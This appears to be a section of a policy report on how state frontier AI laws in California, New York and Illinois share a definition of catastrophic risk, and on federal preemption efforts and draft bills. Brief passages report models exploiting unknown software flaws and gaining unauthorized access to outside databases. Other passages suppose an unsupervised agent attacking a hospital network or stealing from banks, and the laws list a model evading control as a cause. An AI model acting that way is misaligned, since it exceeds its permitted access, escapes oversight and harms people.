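California's definition spread mainly because Governor Newsom had already signed it. The drafts of early 2025 resembled one another because some advocates and researchers worked on several bills, but those drafts still differed, and other states adopted California's exact sentence only after Newsom signed it. Developers also wanted a single text, and legislators wanted to answer the charge that state laws were a "patchwork", which probably helped. Most of the evidence is circumstantial, since it comes from dates, wording and companies' public positions.

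### The same people worked on several bills

The field is small, and some of the same people worked on AI policy in both California and the European Union. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, publicly supported SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. Shortly after the veto, CSIS notes, he began chairing a working group on the EU's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another of the code's working groups and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report's acknowledgments list Bengio among the reviewers of a draft, along with Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI.

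CSIS adds that key state lawmakers coordinated their bills, and that many of the same civil society groups worked on both the European code and the state bills, sometimes with money from the same philanthropies. The Secure AI Project, one of the three groups behind SB 53, also testified for Michigan's HB 4668. That bill's sponsor, Sarah Lightner, is a Republican, so the network extended beyond Democrats.

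These connections explain why four states' texts in the first half of 2025 all combined CBRN weapons with about 100 casualties and $1 billion in damage, but not why one state's wording displaced the others. Exact wording could spread through them too, since Michigan's bill matches the amended Illinois one almost clause for clause. But several versions were spreading through the same network at once. The states' texts differed on whether evasion of control was a cause of catastrophe and on when a developer should be responsible for an attacker's acts. That July, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the differences between the California, New York and Michigan bills showed that the debate was not settled. The European code, on which some of the same people worked, covered more risks than any of these bills.

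### Did developers want one text?

Only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models. CSIS found that largely the same companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave their views on all the frameworks it compared. Each company has an obvious reason to prefer a single definition, because the company could then assess a model once and use the result everywhere.

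In 2025, while legislators were debating the main state bills, Anthropic published a model transparency framework for use at the "federal, state, or international level". By autumn 2026, it was sharing a draft federal bill with members of Congress. The draft borrows language from California's AI laws and keeps the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

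The companies' conduct in Illinois suggests that they did not strongly prefer uniform text. OpenAI first backed the liability bill, SB 3444, which used a different definition, and Anthropic backed SB 3261, which had extra duties. Both then endorsed SB 315, which included audits. SB 3444's unusual wording might not have burdened OpenAI much, because the bill also accepted other states' frameworks. Even so, both companies seem to have cared more about the duties and liabilities attached to a definition than about its wording.

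Companies had a clearer influence on those duties. New York's legislators removed mandatory outside evaluations from the RAISE Act after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and dropped it before the final vote. Once a bill requires only plans, reports and honest statements, a company has less reason to fight over the definition.

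### The charge of a patchwork

David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, cited 1,200 state bills as a sign of "50 states going in 50 different directions". The Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that wants federal law to replace state AI laws, objected more specifically to state rules with "varied definitions, thresholds, compliance timelines, and enforcement mechanisms". A state that copies California's definition avoids adding to the variation in definitions and thresholds.

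MultiState (2025) pointed out this advantage in October 2025, two months before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, noting that her signature could give two major states aligned rules. After she signed it, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that the act "harmonizes directly with existing rules" instead of adding to a patchwork. Both comments come from outsiders, so they don't establish why legislators acted.

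All three statutes offer some evidence of motive, because they let developers meet certain duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) takes this as a sign that the states were legislating with future federal rules in mind. That is persuasive for California, whose legislature wrote its clause when no other state had a frontier AI law, but less so for Illinois, whose first draft copied the clause with California's name still in it. Illinois later made the clause harder to use. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a federal standard will qualify there only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own, a condition that a legislature concerned mainly with uniformity would not have added.

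Defenders of state regulation also had an answer that didn't depend on copying. Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*, which makes a conservative case for state laws, argues that counting bills exaggerates the problem because most of them fail. It relies on the Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus*, which found that only 33 of the 276 AI-related state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 regulate how private businesses develop or use AI. That proportion is small partly because the total includes budget items and rules on child abuse images, but 33 laws in three years is still far fewer than 1,200.

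### A text that a governor had already signed

Newsom's signing of SB 53 showed that the definition could become law despite lobbying in the state where most large developers are based, and that a governor who had vetoed an earlier frontier AI bill would accept it. CSIS describes a "lock-in effect" in which legislators in New York and Massachusetts quickly brought their bills closer to SB 53 once it had reached its final, less controversial form.

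Illinois provides the best evidence of why the wording spread. After SB 53 became law, Representative Daniel Didech replaced the definition from his stalled 2025 bill with California's, and Senator Mary Edly-Allen also started from California's text. Both sponsors evidently preferred adapting an enacted law to negotiating a new definition.

The sponsors of SB 315 did take some risks, including annual audits that California's legislature had dropped. They may have added audits but left the definition alone because a sponsor can tell voters about an audit, whereas almost nobody would notice a better definition of catastrophe, and any change to its wording would invite another argument with the companies' lawyers. Minnesota's sponsors did rewrite the thresholds, but their bills also covered nearly every AI model, so the bills' failure is little evidence about the definition.

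This explanation is hard to separate from the patchwork charge, because either could lead a legislator to copy California's definition. But a sponsor worried about a patchwork would probably also copy the reporting deadlines, and one worried about passage would probably leave out the audits. Illinois's SB 315 includes audits and doesn't copy the deadlines, which suggests that legislators there treated the definition as settled and spent their effort on other provisions.

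### Where CSIS and the IAPP disagree

Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe a "Sacramento effect" in *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session*, an analysis for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). They say California set the terms and other states, beginning with New York, followed. The phrase echoes the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's name for the way European Union rules become standards elsewhere.

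CSIS instead describes "coevolution," with no single government exporting its rules. It says state bills, the European code and companies' own policies developed together from the autumn of 2023, through "parallel cross-pollinating processes" among the same experts, advocates and firms.

The two accounts conflict on whether influence ran in one direction or several, but they mostly describe different things. CSIS compares nine frameworks, including European and voluntary ones, mainly to explain why they share duties such as publishing a safety plan. The IAPP explains what US states did after California legislated. On the definition of catastrophe, CSIS is right about the period before September 2025, when Illinois's bill listed evasion of control before California's amended text appeared. The IAPP is right about the period after that, and CSIS comes close to conceding this when it describes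 a "lock-in effect."

Their predictions also differ. CSIS thinks state bills lose their most controversial provisions and become more alike, and that Michigan's may do the same. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan found that most of the new frontier bills added something to California's law, and they expect state AI regulation in general to keep diverging. Illinois's act, which passed after they wrote, partly supports both views because it has California's definition but a different set of duties.

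### What uniform wording saves

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", because developers of advanced models operate in those states and nationwide. This is a fair description of the definition itself, because a company that has worked out whether its model could give expert-level help with a nerve agent can use that analysis in all three states.

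The claim is weaker for the surrounding duties. The pseudonymous newsletter writer lockestep1776 points out in *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine* that the states harmonized their thresholds but not their deadlines. A developer subject to both California's 15-day rule and New York's 72-hour rule will follow the shorter one, the newsletter argues, so New York will in practice set the deadline for a company in Palo Alto. This is roughly correct for incidents that both laws cover, once New York's act takes effect in January 2027. Companies will then have a uniform deadline, set by the strictest state, even though no one copied it.

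A shared definition of catastrophic risk could also make it easier for officials in three states to combine evidence from their incident reports. Producing evidence about AI risks for later policy is one purpose of SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law.

States could also try different methods of enforcement. The law firm Akerman observes that California and New York have no clear way yet to verify that a developer follows its own safety plan, a gap that Illinois's audits are meant to fill. If the audits find failures that officials in the other two states missed, a difference in definitions will not be the reason. The comparison will still be weak, because the same few companies are subject to all three laws, and an auditor hired for Illinois may change how a company behaves everywhere.

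### One text, three interpretations

A state's courts don't have to follow another state's reading of the same words. Suppose an employee approves an AI agent's actions in batches of 500 without reading them, and one batch contains a cyberattack on a hospital network that kills 60 patients. The definition covers the attack only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A California judge, whom the legislature has told to construe SB 53 liberally, might find that unread approvals are not meaningful oversight, while a New York judge might decide that a person who could have stopped the attack was supervising it. A cautious developer would have to plan for the broader reading and would lose little by doing so, but it would not know in advance which reading was broader.

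Judges may rarely get the chance to disagree, because only attorneys general can sue for the penalties and a company facing a $1 million fine may prefer to settle. Differences are more likely to come from the officials who administer the laws. *Trust but Verify* lists decisions that California has to make early, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed their safety plans should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. New York and Illinois will have to make many of the same decisions through different agencies.

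Only a small circle of people works on these laws, which probably makes it easier to interpret the laws consistently. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. But two others have gone to work for companies regulated by the policy they helped shape, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for Anthropic and Dean Ball for OpenAI.

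### Corrections do not travel

If California adopts the amendment that OpenAI proposed after the Hugging Face break-in, similar limits on what developers must report will remain in New York and Illinois until each legislature passes its own amendment, on its own schedule. In the meantime, sponsors would have to choose between keeping a known gap and making the laws less uniform. Illinois also kept California's name for a type of theft, and a later amendment in California would not correct that either.

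Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that Congress could "lock in a standard that cannot keep up" with the technology. Copying among states carries a milder form of that risk, because any state can still change its own law before the others do. The group also complains that SB 53 gives officials no plan or legal authority for an emergency response when a catastrophe is imminent. A state that copies the law will repeat omissions like this one unless its legislators look for them.

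### Smaller and slower harms

CSIS calls the most widely accepted measures in these frameworks a "minimum common denominator", meaning they are what all the interested parties would accept, not what would be enough. The casualty thresholds have the same weakness. A nerve agent attack that kills 30 people and injures nobody else falls below them in all three states, even if a frontier model designed the nerve agent.

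The single-incident rule may also exclude harm that builds up gradually, even if one AI system causes all of it. If an unsupervised system stole $3 million from a different bank each day for a year, the total would be about $1.1 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 365 separate incidents.

So far, no incident seems to have met the threshold. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that leading AI laboratories recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Companies must still plan for catastrophes on that scale, but the definition hardly applies to the incidents that have occurred. *Trust but Verify* reports that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases, and predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more serious.

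One reply is that a frontier AI law need not cover everything, because other laws can deal with lesser harms. State legislators have largely given up on comprehensive AI laws in favour of specific ones. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan counted more than 60 bills on chatbots in 30 states, and separate bills on health care, automated decisions and pricing. The reply is more convincing for biased hiring than for a chemical attack that kills 30 people, because no other kind of AI bill requires developers to plan for such an attack.

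### Was a narrow scope the price of passage?

Supporters of the definition can also reply that a broader law would not have passed. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed while more modest ones became law. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which had a damage threshold of $500 million, half of SB 53's, and also covered other grave harms to public safety and security. An earlier, much smaller version of SB 53 passed the state Senate 37 to 0, when its subjects were a public computing cluster, foundation models and whistleblowers (Bennett 2025, *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)*).

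But SB 1047 contained much else that companies disliked. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, which CSIS calls one of its most controversial provisions, and would have imposed duties on the operators of computing clusters. In the part of the veto message that CSIS quotes, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". He was objecting there to the exclusion of smaller models, not to a broad definition of catastrophe.

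Later events also suggest that legislators had room to do more. California's casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50 during the bill's passage, and Newsom still signed it. Eight months later, the Illinois House voted 110 to 0 for audits that California had dropped. A short list of causes may well have helped the bill pass in California in 2025, when the veto was recent. That argument is much weaker for the states that copied the list later, because no legislature appears to have tested whether a somewhat broader definition would pass with otherwise similar duties.

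### Critics who oppose state laws altogether

Uniform wording does little to satisfy critics who think that states should not regulate frontier models at all. Kevin Frazier argues in Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, that one state's preferences for AI models reach the whole country. A pig farmer can build separate pens to satisfy Californians, he argues, but a laboratory cannot train one model for California and another for everyone else, because each training run may take months and cost a fortune. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Frazier called such laws "parochial" and "unneighborly".

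His argument is strongest against a law that controls how developers train models or whether they can release them, as New York's original act would have. It is weaker against the three enacted laws, since a company can send much the same plan to all three states without retraining its models.

Others see the copying as part of the harm. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* warns that the worst state AI proposals are "contagious", and Adam Thierer, a fellow at the institute, told Congress that states were importing European-style regulation (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). The Civitas Institute argues that if California wrongly regulates some useful kind of AI, people in other states lose the resulting innovations without having voted for the law. Once several states have copied the mistake, California can no longer undo the damage alone.

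Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025) that Congress should govern the national AI market, and that its failure to act does not entitle states to fill the gap with sweeping laws. They rely on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine under which courts can strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce excessively. When states use identical definitions, it is harder to show that developers face contradictory rules, but challengers could still argue that the burden is too great for the benefit.

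In the Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), Patrick McLaughlin compares what he calls a "50-state tollbooth problem" to shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany. Even if the tolls had been identical, a merchant would have had to pay each one. Similarly, a developer in Illinois must pay a share of the act's administrative costs and file a statement of ownership, however familiar the definition is. The act's audits could cost much more. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that no infrastructure exists to carry them out credibly. The audits do not begin until 2028, which leaves some time for it to develop.

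Not all free-market institutions share this hostility. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report on the California, New York and Illinois laws, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. His reasoning supports the duties in these laws better than it supports the definition. A developer can rewrite its safety plan when its models gain new abilities, but changing the figure of 50 people or adding a cause to the list would now require three legislatures to act.

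## How have the White House and Congress tried to block state AI laws?

Congress failed at least twice in 2025 to pass a general ban on state AI laws, and that December President Trump issued an executive order instead. None of these efforts would have replaced the states' definitions of catastrophe with a federal one. By early December 2026, the efforts had not displaced California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, and the Justice Department does not appear to have sued over any of the three. But White House opposition helped stop a similar bill in Utah.

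### The moratorium and the defence bill

The 2025 reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority, at one point included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The moratorium targeted state AI laws in general, so it would presumably have blocked laws on biological weapons as well as laws on hiring software.

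No state had enacted a weapons-based definition by that date. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act 19 days earlier, but Governor Hochul had not signed it, and California's SB 53 did not yet require safety plans. The moratorium would therefore have discouraged states from adopting the definition, since few legislators would fight over a law their state could not enforce until 2035.

Republicans tried again in November, seeking to attach preemption to the annual defence authorization bill. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, described them as "again shopping language" to preempt the enforcement of state AI laws. Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 by then, so a ban on enforcement could have disabled a weapons-based definition that was already law. The statute's words would have stayed in place, but California's attorney general could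 not have sought fines, and a developer could have ignored its own safety plan with little risk of a penalty. This attempt also failed.

### What the executive order says about catastrophe

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump argues that state AI laws create a patchwork of 50 regimes, increasingly force companies to build ideological bias into models, and sometimes regulate beyond the state's borders. The only state law he cites as an example is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination".

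The order does not mention catastrophic risk, CBRN weapons or frontier AI laws, although California had enacted SB 53 more than two months earlier. It does not exempt frontier AI laws either. Under Section 8, two of the president's advisers must draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. The draft must leave child safety, computing and data center infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI to the states. Catastrophic risk is not among these subjects, though the advisers may add "other topics as shall be determined".

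That list restricts only the draft law. KUER (2026), a Utah public radio station, described child safety as one of the order's exceptions to federal preemption, but the order does not stop the Justice Department from suing over a state's child safety law.

An order of this kind instructs federal officials and does not displace state law by itself. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, told MS NOW that without action by Congress the president has "no free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws or punish states for passing them (*Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI*). The Justice Department can argue in court that a state law violates the Constitution, so Weiser's claim is too broad if he means that the federal government cannot sue. But his position on preemption is strong, because a court would need a federal statute or a valid regulation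 that displaces the state law.

### The order's instruments

The order gives federal agencies several ways to put pressure on states.

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

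The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026 to publish a review of state AI laws, identifying "onerous" ones and those the task force should consider challenging. At a minimum, it had to identify laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information.

States with laws on that list would lose access to certain funds from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which extends internet service. The condition covers only "non-deployment" funds, which do not pay for building networks. Federal agencies must also consider attaching conditions to their other discretionary grants. A state that already had an objectionable law could then keep a grant by agreeing not to enforce the law while it received the money.

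Once Commerce publishes its list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must begin considering, within 90 days, a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This instrument fits the frontier laws best because they mostly require reporting and disclosure.

The wording on disclosure could bring SB 53 onto the Commerce list, since the law makes large developers publish their safety plans and summaries of their risk assessments. The wording on truthful outputs is a poor match for the law, which lets developers choose their own safeguards and so does not require a model to withhold true answers, such as how to make a nerve agent. New York's original act would have been easier to attack on this point, because its ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models could have forced a company to change what a model says.

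### Where the government has used them

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force in January 2026. According to an internal memo reported in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, its members come from the Justice Department's Civil Division, the Solicitor General's office and the offices of two senior officials, and it consults David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, about which laws to challenge.

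The Justice Department's main case challenged Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on April 9, and the department asked to join the case about two weeks later, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). The department argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause by compelling and authorizing discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics. Colorado's governor signed a milder replacement on May 14, before any court had ruled on the suits.

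In August the department supported xAI again, in a challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives the federal government's view of a case.

The Federal Trade Commission has also focused on Colorado. The order gave the commission until March 11 to explain when federal law on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The commission voted 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comments on a draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Under the draft, federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration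 targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that Colorado had already repealed the law the draft singled out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told the commission it has no authority to preempt state law.

None of this was directed at the California, New York or Illinois law. It is less clear whether the government has used the Commerce list or the broadband condition. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 review of the year named the main federal attempts as the executive order, a White House framework and the FTC's proposed statement. It mentioned no published list and no state that had lost money, which is only weak evidence that neither instrument has been used. It also wrote that the order "made" states with onerous laws ineligible for the broadband funds, but under the order a state becomes ineligible only after Commerce has identified its law.

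The Justice Department formed another AI group in November 2026, this one to coordinate its own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. The group is also the department's main link to the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, according to Dille (2026), *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

### Would the Colorado arguments work against SB 53?

The equal protection claim would not apply to SB 53, because that law has no rule about discrimination. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers deaths, serious injuries and property damage, regardless of who suffers them.

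xAI's own arguments against Colorado are easier to reuse. It claimed that the state's disclosure rules compelled it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. A developer, or the Justice Department, could say the same about California's requirement to publish a safety plan. The weapons-based definition might help the state here, because California could reply that it requires companies to speak only about disasters on a scale that any government has a strong interest in preventing. A law that made companies publish their views on bias or misinformation would be harder to defend.

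xAI also relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, arguing that Colorado was regulating conduct outside its borders and that the burden on interstate commerce was excessive. California is more exposed to the first of these claims than New York, whose amended act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. In practice, much of the relevant development takes place in California anyway.

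The government may also have political reasons for not suing so far. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the main companies that Illinois's law regulates, endorsed it, so the government would have had to challenge the law without their support. In Colorado and Minnesota, xAI had sued first.

### The March 2026 recommendations

The White House published its legislative framework on March 20, 2026, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", a phrase from the executive order. Under the order, the recommendations could not propose preempting state laws on child safety, AI infrastructure or state procurement, but laws on catastrophic risk had no such protection. If a state bill covered both child safety and engineered diseases, only its child safety provisions would be protected.

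Reactions to the framework were mostly about how strict federal rules should be. EPIC called it "light on protection". Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said it showed the urgency of American leadership in AI. He added that an overly restrictive approach "not calibrated for risk" might invite legal challenges.

CCIA argues for preemption mainly on cost. According to Broadband Breakfast, the group's chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects if companies adopt AI faster. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and covers every kind of state AI law, including the 131 the group says states enacted in 2025 alone. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois can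 account for very little of the savings, because they regulate a handful of developers and place almost no duties on the businesses that adopt AI.

Congress had not enacted the framework by the end of November 2026. Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A ban on state AI laws without a federal standard to replace them now looks unlikely, since almost every senator in both parties voted against one in 2025. More recent proposals, such as the draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), combine preemption with federal duties for developers.

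### The White House and Utah's HB 286

Utah's House Bill 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and child protection plans. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored the bill, and a House committee had approved it without dissent.

On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a memo opposing Utah's HB 286. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which first reported the memo, said it was addressed to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. The office wrote in the one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda".

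The one-line memo gives no reasons and does not mention the bill's definition of catastrophe. NPR, which heard about the memo from Fiefia, reported in *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that it came without an explanation. Michael McKell, the bill's sponsor in the Utah Senate, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when reporters asked, according to KUER.

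The evidence suggests that rewording the definition would not have helped. *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, from the critical newsletter Model Republic, reports that officials spoke to Fiefia several times and told him no changes would make the bill acceptable. The word "unfixable" implies the same. If the White House had disliked only the casualty threshold or the list of causes, it could have asked for an amendment. A concern about national security could in principle involve the definition, since the federal government might regard chemical and nuclear weapons as its own responsibility.

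The child protection plans did not save the bill either. Only two months earlier, the executive order had recognized child safety as a subject for the states, and the White House could have asked Fiefia to keep that part and drop the rest. News From The States reported that ParentsRISE!, an online safety advocacy group, called the bill "the bare minimum" and complained that the White House had offered no specific objections.

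Fiefia defended the bill on the House floor with the story of a teenager named Adam, who he said used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. He said the developer had rushed the chatbot out two weeks early to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety protocols. That argument supports requiring developers to follow a published plan, as the bill would have done for both catastrophic and child safety risks.

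The House majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" the bill, which set it aside, and it never received a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio (2026). Two later accounts differ. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the bill died in the Utah Senate, and Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, says Fiefia withdrew it. Utah Public Radio's account is the most likely because it is the closest in time and names the legislator who made the motion. Fiefia might also have agreed to withdraw the bill after his own party's leader set it aside.

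The memo had no legal force, but it probably worked in Utah because Republicans control the legislature and had reason to avoid a dispute with a Republican president. It would have had less influence in California, New York or Illinois, where Democrats are in charge.

Fiefia still won a primary for a state Senate seat in June, taking 69.5 percent of the vote against a sitting senator. At a panel on December 1, he said he would bring the legislation back in the coming session. He also said states should keep authority over issues such as children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government deals with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That is a large concession from Fiefia, who wrote HB 286, because a frontier model's catastrophic risks almost always cross state lines. He might accept a federal law that replaced half of his bill, but he objected to a proposed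 three-year freeze on state rules, saying three years is "a lifetime in AI".

### State clauses that accept a federal rule

California and Illinois both prepared for a federal rule that leaves their own laws in force. Each state's law has a federal-equivalence clause that lets a developer follow an approved federal rule instead of the state's. Illinois's failed liability bill, SB 3444, would have ceased to apply in that case.

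| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | Illinois SB 3444 (not enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the federal rule | The Office of Emergency Services "may" do so by regulation | The emergency management agency "shall" do so on its website | Nobody |
| What can qualify | A federal law, regulation or guidance document | The same | A federal law or regulation |
| Test | Equivalent or stricter incident reporting, and an intention to address "the catastrophic risk" | Equivalent or stricter incident reporting and audits, and an intention to address "the catastrophic risk" in substantially equivalent ways | "Overlapping requirements" for developers of frontier models |
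| Effect | Following the federal rule satisfies the state's incident-reporting section | Following the federal rule satisfies the act | The act no longer applies |

The clause in the California Legislature's text covers only incident reporting, so a developer that used it would still have to publish a safety plan under state law. The federal document can be voluntary guidance, but a developer that declares it will follow an approved document violates California law if it doesn't.

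The clause in Illinois's SB 315, as enacted, offers developers more but also requires more of the federal rule. The rule must be meant to address "the catastrophic risk in ways that are substantially equivalent to this Act". Because the Act defines "catastrophic risk", the state would compare the federal rule with the Act's own thresholds and listed causes.

A federal regulation might copy Illinois's rules on incident reports and audits but require companies to plan only for CBRN weapons. California could probably approve it, because its reporting rules are equivalent and it is intended to reduce at least part of the catastrophic risk. Illinois would have good grounds to refuse, since a company could comply without considering whether its model might escape control or carry out a cyberattack on its own. A federal rule that applied only to disasters with more than 500 victims would have the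 same problem, because a company could disregard a gas attack that injured 70 people, which Illinois counts as a catastrophe. A federal threshold lower than Illinois's should be no obstacle, because a plan for smaller disasters would also cover larger ones.

The definition also matters in California, though less directly. Both California and Illinois require a federal rule to have equivalent reporting of "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk. A federal rule that required reports of biological attacks alone would fail the test in both states, however short its deadline. Illinois also applies its definition to the federal rule's whole approach to risk, including what companies must do before any incident.

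Under Illinois's clause, the agency "shall" designate "one or more" federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet the conditions, but it cannot do so if none exists. A court would presumably read this as a duty that begins when a suitable federal rule appears. The clause also deems a developer "in compliance with this Act to the extent that" it meets the federal standard. It is unclear whether this would excuse the developer from the whole act, including the ownership statement and the annual fee, or only from the duties that the federal rule also imposes.

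Neither clause protects a state from preemption. If the FCC adopted a weak disclosure standard that validly displaced state law, Illinois could refuse to call it equivalent, but the state's own law would still be displaced. The clauses matter only when the federal government sets a rule and lets states keep theirs. SB 53 also has a narrower exception for cases where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. For example, a defence agency could buy access to a model under terms that forbid the company to reveal how it tested whether the model could help with weapons.

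Illinois's SB 3444 would have stopped applying as soon as the federal government enacted a law or adopted regulations with "overlapping requirements" for developers of frontier models. The bill does not require the federal rule to be equally strict or to concern catastrophe, so a simple registration requirement might have been enough. Because SB 3444 gave developers immunity, such a rule would have ended that protection, and families of people killed in a later attack could again have sued a developer for negligence. In a law that imposed safety duties, the same clause would have favored developers, because a trivial federal rule could have released them from those duties. The bill names no official to decide whether federal requirements overlap, so the families and the developer would first have had to argue in court about whether the act still applied.

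## What do federal bills do with the definition?

Federal drafters copied most of California's definition of catastrophic risk and attached more powers to it. In California, New York and Illinois, the definition determines what developers must plan for and report. In the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, it also determines when the Commerce Department could order a developer to stop using or releasing a model, and which state laws the bill would override. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a similar but apparently shorter definition. Neither appears to have become law by early December 2026.

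### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, to get comments before introducing a bill (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft covers education, research and layoffs as well as frontier models, and its rules for frontier models closely follow state law. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that some of the draft's transparency provisions are "lifted almost verbatim" from SB 53.

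The draft seems to have kept California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, since Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* does not include them among the notable differences it lists between the draft's definitions and those of the states. The draft also kept weapons, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists help with CBRN weapons among the risks that developers would have to mitigate, along with cybersecurity, biosecurity and loss of control.

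But the draft dropped the requirement that the harm come from a single incident, so it would have covered linked attacks and gradual thefts that the state laws probably miss.

### What the sponsors meant by "federalize"

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and "preempt" a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and part of another California law on watermarking AI-generated media.

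The legal mechanism was the same for both groups. Section 121 of the draft, titled "Federalization of State Laws Regulating AI Model Development", "preempts" any state or local law specifically targeting the development of AI models, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

Federal law would have taken over the state requirements for safety plans, incident reports and audits, and state attorneys general could have enforced the federal versions. Voluntary standards would have replaced the state watermarking duties.

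Federalizing the definition of catastrophe would have given Congress control of its wording. California's attorney general could still have sued a developer that ignored its own plan for biological risks. But California's legislature could not have lowered the casualty threshold for those plans or added conventional explosives to the list of causes. The preemption would have expired after three years, and California could presumably have resumed enforcing SB 53 then.

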